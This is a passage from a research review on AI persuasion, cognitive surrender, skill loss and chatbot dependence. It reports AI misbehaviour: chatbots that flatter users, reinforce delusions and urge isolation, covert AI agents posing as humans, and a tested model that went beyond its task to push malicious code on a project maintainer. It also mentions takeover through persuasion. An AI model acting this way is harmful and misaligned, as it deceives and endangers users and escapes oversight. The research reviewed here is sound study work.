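3. The best people at a particular kind of influence, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion
4. Genuinely superhuman persuasion

Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the first two tiers. This low placing is compatible with the experiments in which AI did better than elite debaters and professional canvassers, because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly. The definition includes building relationships, capturing attention, deceiving people and inventing ideologies, as well as arguing in text, and an AI system can be superhuman at one of these skills and mediocre at the rest. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to laboratory results.

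### The replies to the sceptics

One reply is that small effects add up when a chatbot has enough users. Hackenburg, quoted in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, says 900 million people talk to an AI chatbot every week. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* similarly suggests that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content, not the power of any single message.

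Velez and colleagues found a swing of 1 percentage point in their experiment, which was indistinguishable from zero, even though they expected people to be easy to move on the issue they tested. They would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election, but they accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close one. If a company could shift the votes of 10 million users by 1 percentage point, that would be 100,000 votes, more than enough to decide a close election. However, a rival company's chatbot might push the other way.

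Another reply is that some people ask for the AI's opinion, so nobody has to steer the conversation. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, during the midterm campaign. About 0.51% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Both shares are small, and the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are usually the hardest to change. The reply is stronger outside politics, because someone who asks whether to leave a job or which pension to choose also wants an opinion and may not have one yet.

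AI systems can also start conversations themselves. According to Hackenburg, millions of AI agents (programs that act with little supervision) are already talking to people on social media and elsewhere without revealing that they are AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of state-linked workers using it to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies. In an unplanned case during the Institute's own testing, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its task and tried to persuade the person in charge of an open-source software project to accept malicious code.

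Agents like these don't have to wait for someone to open an app and mention the right subject. But people ignore most strangers who contact them, and online platforms can demand proof that an account belongs to a person. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the best-known field test of covert AI accounts, the Zurich experiment on Reddit. The accounts did very well, but they didn't have to find willing listeners, because people post their opinions on that forum to have them challenged.

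The sceptics may also be looking for effects too small to see. Velez and colleagues had a control group, final survey answers from more than 2,500 people and complete records of what their chatbot had written, and they could only just detect its effect. Someone observing an election has none of these, and couldn't distinguish a 1-point shift from the effects of candidates, the economy and the weather. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence that AI is not yet changing votes on a dramatic scale, but poor evidence against a small effect.

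Linch is much more worried about future AI persuasion than about today's. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI could soon influence people far better than the most gifted human can, and that many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover involve this ability. Whether the obstacles that sceptics describe would remain depends on which abilities improve. A model that only argued better would still have to wait for people to bring up the subject, but one that was also better at attracting attention and building relationships would have more conversations, and more of them would be with people who already trusted it.

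## How readily do people let AI think for them?

People who often ask a chatbot questions and adopt its answers without checking them could hand over control of their beliefs without any skilled persuasion. The answers rest on the chatbot's judgement, which the company that runs it can change. A hidden persuader has to find a way to raise its subject and loses users who notice what it is doing, but neither problem arises when people ask the question themselves and accept the answer.

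In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person uses a tool such as a calculator for part of a task but stays in charge. Nave says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that in cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's decision "as their own without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

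### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people made a total of 9,593 attempts at reasoning puzzles. The puzzles came from a test in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen, many people would say that the pen costs £1. The correct answer is 50p, because if the pen cost £1, the notebook would cost £11 and the total would be £12.

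Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o in a window beside each puzzle as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, with a short explanation either way. The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory, about a third of whom had no AI.

| First experiment | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
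| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Accuracy rose by 25 points when the AI was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. People opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People with AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. People who had faced more wrong advice were not detectably less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

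When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80% of the time, but this figure overstates the AI's influence. Its wrong answer was the one people were already tempted to give, and people without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many who adopted the answer would have given it anyway. Random assignment allows a better estimate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all trials, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If an unopened chat had no effect, accuracy fell by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points, when they did open it. So for every 100 times people consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, its advice led them to miss about 27 puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

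Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from participants' answers, because they could not observe how much anyone thought. A participant might have worked through the chatbot's explanation carefully and been wrongly convinced, which would be a mistake in reasoning rather than a surrender of it.

### Hurry, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and on that one the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People in a hurry opened the chat slightly less often than those with unlimited time, on 49.9% of puzzles compared with 53.9%, and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate, although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right when it was right, well above what people with unlimited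 time managed alone, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. That group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

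| Third experiment: correct answers | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (one puzzle each) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles on their own. Wrong advice still lowered the rewarded group's score by 19 points from this higher baseline, compared with a 12-point drop from the other group's own baseline. This comparison is rough because each person attempted only one puzzle unaided, but it provides no evidence that motivation protects people from bad advice. The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback helped more, and outside a laboratory people seldom learn straight away that an answer was wrong.

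Across the three experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time and corrected it 19.7% of the time. In the remaining cases they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong. For each standard deviation of extra trust in AI, the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it were about four times as high. People who enjoy demanding thinking, and those who scored well on a short reasoning test, were less likely to follow wrong answers. These are correlations, and someone who is good at reasoning tests would spot more errors in reasoning puzzles whatever they thought of AI.

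### The disappearance of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people know when to withhold an answer, which the puzzles did not measure. Its five experiments, led from the University of Milano-Bicocca, involved 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got the questions wrong.

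The most striking results come from different parts of the study, all without money at stake.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" or no answer | 44% | 3% | Second experiment |
| Confidence, out of 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | Third experiment |
| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% | Experiments combined |

The fall from 44% to 3% was the largest of the five. Across all five, people declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the time without AI, and between 1% and 6% with it. People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so the AI must have replaced some answers they would have got right, rather than only filling gaps in their knowledge.

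People's confidence also matched their accuracy less well when they used AI. In the third experiment, people without AI were right 28% of the time and rated their confidence at about 30. People with AI were right 10% of the time but rated their confidence at 76.

In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. These participants asked for advice a little less often and got more answers right, but they still rarely declined. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it, as it now often does in search engines. With money at stake, the AI group answered 14% of questions correctly, declined 7% and got 79% wrong. At those rates, a person would lose about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents in the group without AI.

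Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people who followed it can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But whether trust is sensible depends on what people know about the adviser, and nobody had told the participants that this one was unreliable. Most had probably found chatbots right far more often than wrong. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question but often got the others right, so participants who deferred just as much to a better model might have become more accurate. The study shows how much accuracy people can lose when they trust an unreliable chatbot, but not how often that happens.

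### When deference pays

Relying on others who know more is often rational, as the philosophical case for trusting experts holds, and Shaw and Nave accept that the same can be true of AI. Their first experiment makes it possible to calculate how reliable an AI must be for people to gain from having it. In round numbers, people got 46% of puzzles right alone, 71% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases:

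Accuracy with AI = 71*p* + 31(1 − *p*) = 31 + 40*p*

If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, people's expected accuracy with it is 31 + 40*p* percent. This is higher than the 46% they scored alone when *p* is above 37.5% (about 36% using the unrounded figures). The AI in the experiment was right about half the time, which gives an expected accuracy of 51%, so people did better on average with it than alone. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would score 67%.

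People can also defer too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have ignored good advice or not known how to ask for it. Either way, readiness to adopt an AI's answer varies with the person and the task, and experienced professionals don't automatically defer to it.

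The break-even point also depends on how good people are without help. It is 53% for the group with rewards and feedback, who got 64.2% right alone. If people became less skilled, the break-even point would fall. For example, if the 46% dropped to 40% and the other figures stayed the same, people would gain from an AI that was right only 22.5% of the time. So someone who loses skill by relying on AI, as happened at the import firm whose staff fell out of practice, then has more reason to keep relying on it.

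### What an average gain leaves out

The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. That is reasonable for puzzles, but a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a right one saves in effort. Suppose each right answer lost to bad advice does 20 times as much harm as each right answer gained does good. The AI then has to be right more than 92% of the time (300 ÷ 325) before people benefit. An AI could meet that threshold on ordinary questions but fall short on the rare ones where mistakes do the most harm.

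It also matters whether people can notice the AI's errors. If they had relied on their own judgement whenever the AI was wrong, they would have scored 46% on those puzzles instead of 31%, and access to the AI could not have lowered their scores. Their steady confidence suggests that they mostly couldn't tell when it was wrong. Nave's standard for a good AI system is that it helps people when it is right and leaves them no worse off when it is wrong.

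People who don't notice an assistant's errors are also easier to mislead deliberately. Suppose the trusted assistant in Barnes's scenario gave excellent answers to 95 questions in 100 and slanted the other five, on matters such as how to vote or which of its owner's products to buy. Its users would still benefit on average, so their overall results would give them no reason to stop using it. The experiments didn't test an assistant like this, and people may be more careful about such matters than about puzzles. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw said that the experiments were a clean demonstration, not a complete map of how people use AI, and that surrender can improve accuracy and speed but "shifts agency to AI".

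### Does skill decline?

A single experiment can't show how years of deferring to AI affect a person. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Nave worries that people may eventually lose the capacity to think. The evidence so far is about much smaller losses, and most of it comes from people who were still learning.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions for 10 to 15 minutes, some with access to GPT-5. The software then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions.

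| Final questions, without AI | Correct: had used AI | Correct: had not | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's result probably overstates the harm. The experiment excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in that group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

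In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final questions. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and did about as well as people who had worked without AI. Because participants chose how to use the AI, other differences between them could explain the gap. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the effect may have worn off within hours. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers, and some may have been annoyed to lose the help.

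*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned something new with or without AI. Those who used AI did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. The developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve ordering puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could get an AI hint for a small penalty. The share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. People did better with AI than they later did alone, so a teacher or employer who saw only the assisted work would overestimate their skill. Every group improved over the session, so AI didn't take away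 a skill people already had. It may have slowed their learning, since those who could get hints for a small penalty improved less than those who had none, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

Something similar may be happening to students on a large scale. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Among high-school students it fell by 31%, and among ten-year-olds it did not detectably change. Students also became relatively faster at word problems in unsupervised placement tests, but not in supervised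 ones.

College students also seemed to remember less. On supervised test questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would once have answered a question correctly, about 53% would now. The confidence interval is wide, from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds, and the data don't identify who used AI. But the odds rose by 85% in unsupervised tests, which is hard to explain if students had merely become worse at word problems or the course had changed. Rismanchian and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 students. Those who had GPT-4 while practising mathematics did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in an exam without it.

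People who are already skilled may be less vulnerable. The best evidence about them comes from doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, some of whom now use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, doctors working without the software found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before it came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the patients or the workload could have caused some or all of the fall.

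A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. After they stopped using it, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were not detectably different from their starting level. With only 13 doctors, the trial could have missed a small loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied only six doctors and found that training with the software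 improved trainees' later work.

These doctors may have fared better than the students because of the type of help they got. The software points to a spot, but the doctor still has to steer the camera, examine the spot and decide what it is, and so keeps practicing. A chatbot that supplies a finished answer can remove that practice. None of these studies followed the closest parallel to cognitive surrender, which would be a lawyer or analyst who had to work without a chatbot after years of letting it do the reasoning.

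## Can conversations with a chatbot make people dependent on it?

People can become dependent on a chatbot by losing a skill, but they can also come to need its reassurance, its company or the purpose it seems to give them. The evidence on this second kind of dependence includes ratings of real conversations, reports of people who became delusional, and trials in which volunteers talked to a chatbot for a month.

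### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic, where Sharma worked, gives the example of someone thinking of quitting a job. Claude would distort their beliefs if it gave them a false idea of what other work they are suited to. It would distort their value judgements if it led them to put salary first when they care more about creative work. It would distort their actions if it wrote a cover letter that left out their real motives and they sent it unchanged.

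To protect privacy, the researchers had models do the reading:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It also discarded those in which the user meant harm.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Failing to correct a wrong statistic was mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot was severe.
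3. The larger model described what happened in each conversation, and software grouped similar descriptions. The researchers read summaries of the groups.

The table applies the severe rates to an invented 100 million conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | Rated severe | In 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 77,000 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
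| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

These are counts of conversations with disempowerment potential, not of people harmed. A user may ignore bad advice, and one person may account for many conversations. The rates also come only from Claude, and other chatbots have different users and behave differently.

The severe ratings are less certain than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that standard counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. About 1 conversation in 113 had moderate potential to distort actions. If the model wrongly rated 2% of those conversations as severe, that error alone would produce about as many severe cases as the study found.

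Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are higher, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot. But some of these cases could be mistakes, since a model can't determine who was right in a quarrel from one side's account.

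### Who hands over decisions, and about what

Conversations about personal subjects carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or society. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Users usually asked for the verdicts and instructions they got. Some asked whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude told them to leave. Others asked for complete messages to send to someone they were dating, and Claude wrote them, chose the emojis and said how many hours to wait. A few sent the messages and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

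The researchers also rated four conditions they expected to make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 conversation in 300. Severe attachment, in which the user's sense of identity was tied to the AI, appeared in 1 in 1,200, and severe reliance in 1 in 2,500. Severe authority projection, in which users submitted to Claude as a master or a god, appeared in 1 in 3,900. Potential for distortion generally rose with the severity of each condition.

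One group of heavily reliant users asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first" and worried about running out of messages. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user seemed to have no working support from other people. The study rated each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who consulted Claude about everything in fifty short chats, and its rate of 1 in 2,500 is not the share of users who are dependent.

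The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the rise. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

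Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, often because the users had expressed regret. People who had adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 made-up prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement. The share of replies that did take over the user's judgement changed little when they chose the ones the model scored highest. On these prompts, at least, this kind of training would do little to correct the problem.

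### Beliefs that tie people to a chatbot

Some people become attached to a chatbot through an idea they develop with it. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis. He then asked it for advice on self-development, and within eight weeks he believed he belonged to an international resistance movement. He also thought he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them. He was eventually admitted to a psychiatric ward. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

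Knowing how chatbots work doesn't always protect people. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case of a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania. She had worked on language models herself, according to López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. She hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect her dead brother, and it told her that she was "not crazy" and was "at the edge of something".

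The most detailed evidence comes from the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them, or whose families said so. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 391,562 messages. Where the chatbot was known, most of the messages were exchanged with GPT-4o. Nine logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One user tried to found a church. Another started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

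Such beliefs can make it hard to stop using a chatbot. Someone who thinks they have made a great discovery with it may see it as the only colleague who understands the work. Someone who thinks it is conscious may feel that leaving would betray it. Several of the 19 worried that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and devised rituals and coded messages to preserve its memory. One user began to suspect that the chatbot had lied but decided to stay, telling it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

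### Flattery, agreement and isolation

Judging from the logs, a spiral could develop when a user offers an idea, the chatbot praises it and adds to it, and the user returns with a bolder version. In Moore and colleagues' data, the chatbots described users or their ideas as having great significance in 37.5% of their messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is a correlation, and people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express such interest.

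The same team tried to work out who was influencing whom. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how strongly such a message raised the odds of further ones, and how fast its influence faded:

Influence after *t* turns = initial influence × e^(−*λt*)

Each of the four routes in the table has its own rate of fading, *λ*. An influence of 1 multiplies the odds of another delusional message by about 2.7, and an influence of 0 leaves them unchanged.

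| Route of influence | Initial influence | Time to halve, in turns | Influence after five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.24 |

A user's delusional message has a very strong but brief effect on the chatbot. Once the chatbot starts going along with the delusion, its own earlier messages help keep it doing so. A version of the statistical model that assumed chatbots had no influence on users fitted the chat logs much worse.

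A two-way spiral would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the chatbots changed what people believed. If a person and a chatbot spent an hour discussing one strange theory, each side's messages would predict the other's, whatever was driving the conversation. The labels were also imperfect, since most human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time when the model labelled a user's message delusional. Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment could settle the question, but that deliberately exposing people to such a chatbot would be unethical.

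Isolation can strengthen the spiral by removing people who might object. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists press reports of chatbots encouraging users to isolate themselves. One told a man who believed he was living in a simulation to cut all his social ties and stop taking his medication. Another portrayed a young man's parents as dangerous. Milder flattery may also strain relationships. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments by Myra Cheng and others in which people who had talked to a flattering AI about a real quarrel became less willing to repair the relationship.

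### Why the cases don't give a rate

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, about half from the people affected and half from others, mostly partners and relatives. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. In 47 of those, the person believed the AI was conscious, and in 50 the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Social isolation appeared in 57% of all 185 reports and job loss in 17%.

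These percentages describe people who chose to report harm to a support group, the Human Line Project. Someone who used a chatbot just as heavily but came to no harm would have had no reason to fill in the form. Many of the 19 chat logs came through the same group, so the two sets of evidence aren't fully independent. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early warning, not as an estimate of how common such harm is or as evidence of what causes it.

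Hospital records give a better idea of how common chatbot-linked psychosis is. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use, or about 1 patient in 7,700. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases, and it had rarely set off new ones. Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, when people often search for an explanation of what is happening to them.

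This isn't the rate among chatbot users either. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched for keywords such as "ChatGPT", so it would miss patients whose doctors never asked about AI. But the result fits the experience of the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous, who expected a wave of such patients after reading the news and never saw one, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

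Individual cases can't show whether chatbot use caused the illness. Østergaard concludes that his patient's case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, which is more plausible because the patient had no earlier illness. But mania often begins in early adulthood, and it makes people talk more and take on grand projects, so the heavy chatbot use could have been partly an early symptom. The illness could also have led him to use the chatbot more, and that use could then have made the illness worse.

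### A month with a friendly chatbot

Randomised trials can show cause and effect, but only for milder effects. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for about a month, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Does AI give you a warm inner glow*. The trial compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, as well as different types of conversation. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that both the text or voice format and the type of conversation affected how emotionally dependent people became. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent, though this is only a correlation. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial couldn't show whether they would have been better off without it.

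*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial that varied the chatbot's friendliness. The researchers recruited 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in users, while the coldest was formal and avoided any relationship. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

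The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| Felt understood | +10.3 |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |

The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People also felt less understood as the month went on, whichever version they used. Yet they became sadder at the end of conversations, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. When the study finished, 44% chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, even though it took extra time.

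Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking, which also occurs in addiction. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Some would have been in this group by chance, but the friendlier versions added about 4 people to it for every 100 who used them. Friendliness combined with personal conversations added about 9. The classification isn't a diagnosis, and saying in a survey that you want more AI company is weaker evidence of dependence than being unable to stop.

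The month of conversations brought no clear benefit. The friendlier versions briefly lifted people's mood but made no detectable difference to their emotional health or social lives. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But their emotional health was about the same as that of a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. The researchers therefore suspect that people who discussed personal matters missed out on a benefit more than they were directly harmed, though people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

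Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level that produces the most attachment. A company that chose its chatbot's personality by users' first impressions would overestimate how much users would enjoy it a month later. Another randomised trial, which Sharma and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern for advice. Participants tended to follow an AI's suggestions about their personal lives, but doing so left them no better off in the long run.

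### How close is this to selling one's agency?

In a knowing exchange, people would understand what control they were giving up and would gain knowledge or power in return. The Claude users who asked to be told what to do come closest to that understanding. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude obliging. But people can ask for instructions without foreseeing how a habit of asking will affect them, and the users who regretted sending messages Claude had written plainly hadn't foreseen it. Even the most explicit cases, in which users called Claude "Master", are hard to interpret because some were role-play.

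People who use AI companions often know that they rely on them, mostly for comfort. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults said they stayed with an AI partner because it was always available, demanded little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. Some users dislike relying on an AI but keep doing it. A woman in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I don't have anyone else to turn to".

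The knowledge and power people seem to gain are greatest in delusions, such as having a way to beat the stock market or a mission to save Europe, but they aren't real. Delusions also undermine consent. In 40.5% of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the person had lost insight, meaning that they couldn't recognise that they were ill. Østergaard's patient started out wanting only help with his thesis and gradually came to believe he had a mission.

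None of these studies describes someone who knowingly and permanently gave up control and got real knowledge or power in return. But the studies were unlikely to find such a person, because the trials lasted a month, the case reports concern people who came to harm, and the Claude study excluded purely technical conversations, where a programmer or a financial analyst might gain the most by letting the AI decide.

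## What protects people's judgement?

Developers can change how a model behaves, app makers can change what people see around a conversation, employers can change how their staff use AI, and governments can ban some practices. Most of these protections have little evidence behind them. European law now requires a label in many cases telling people they are talking to an AI, but such a label hardly affects how much the AI persuades them.

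### Changing the model

Developers can train a model not to flatter or manipulate its users. Anthropic reports that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, has declined from one generation of its models to the next but hasn't disappeared. The company considers this training necessary but not sufficient, because many users ask for the verdicts and ready-made messages that replace their own judgement. Its safeguards also work mainly on one exchange at a time. Someone who asks "should I send this?" forty times a week may get forty reasonable answers, none of which would reveal the habit. Anthropic suggests studying patterns across a user's conversations, though this would mean analysing more of what people tell a chatbot in private.

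Users' approval can work against protection, because people tend to like such conversations at the time and a company may train its model on their ratings. Protection can also make a chatbot less useful. A chatbot that asks what a user wants to say before drafting a message to an estranged brother may help one person think but annoy another who only needed a draft. In the month-long British trial, though, the friendlier chatbots were more engaging without being more helpful, so making them less friendly might reduce the attention users give them but not make them much less helpful.

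A developer can also train or instruct a model not to argue for falsehoods. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments more than halved its success at promoting conspiracy theories and barely weakened its debunking. Because listeners are bad at spotting false claims, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy persuasive AI. Some models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so many developers have room to improve. But a truthful model can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention, and many disputes, such as how high a minimum wage should be, aren't only about facts.

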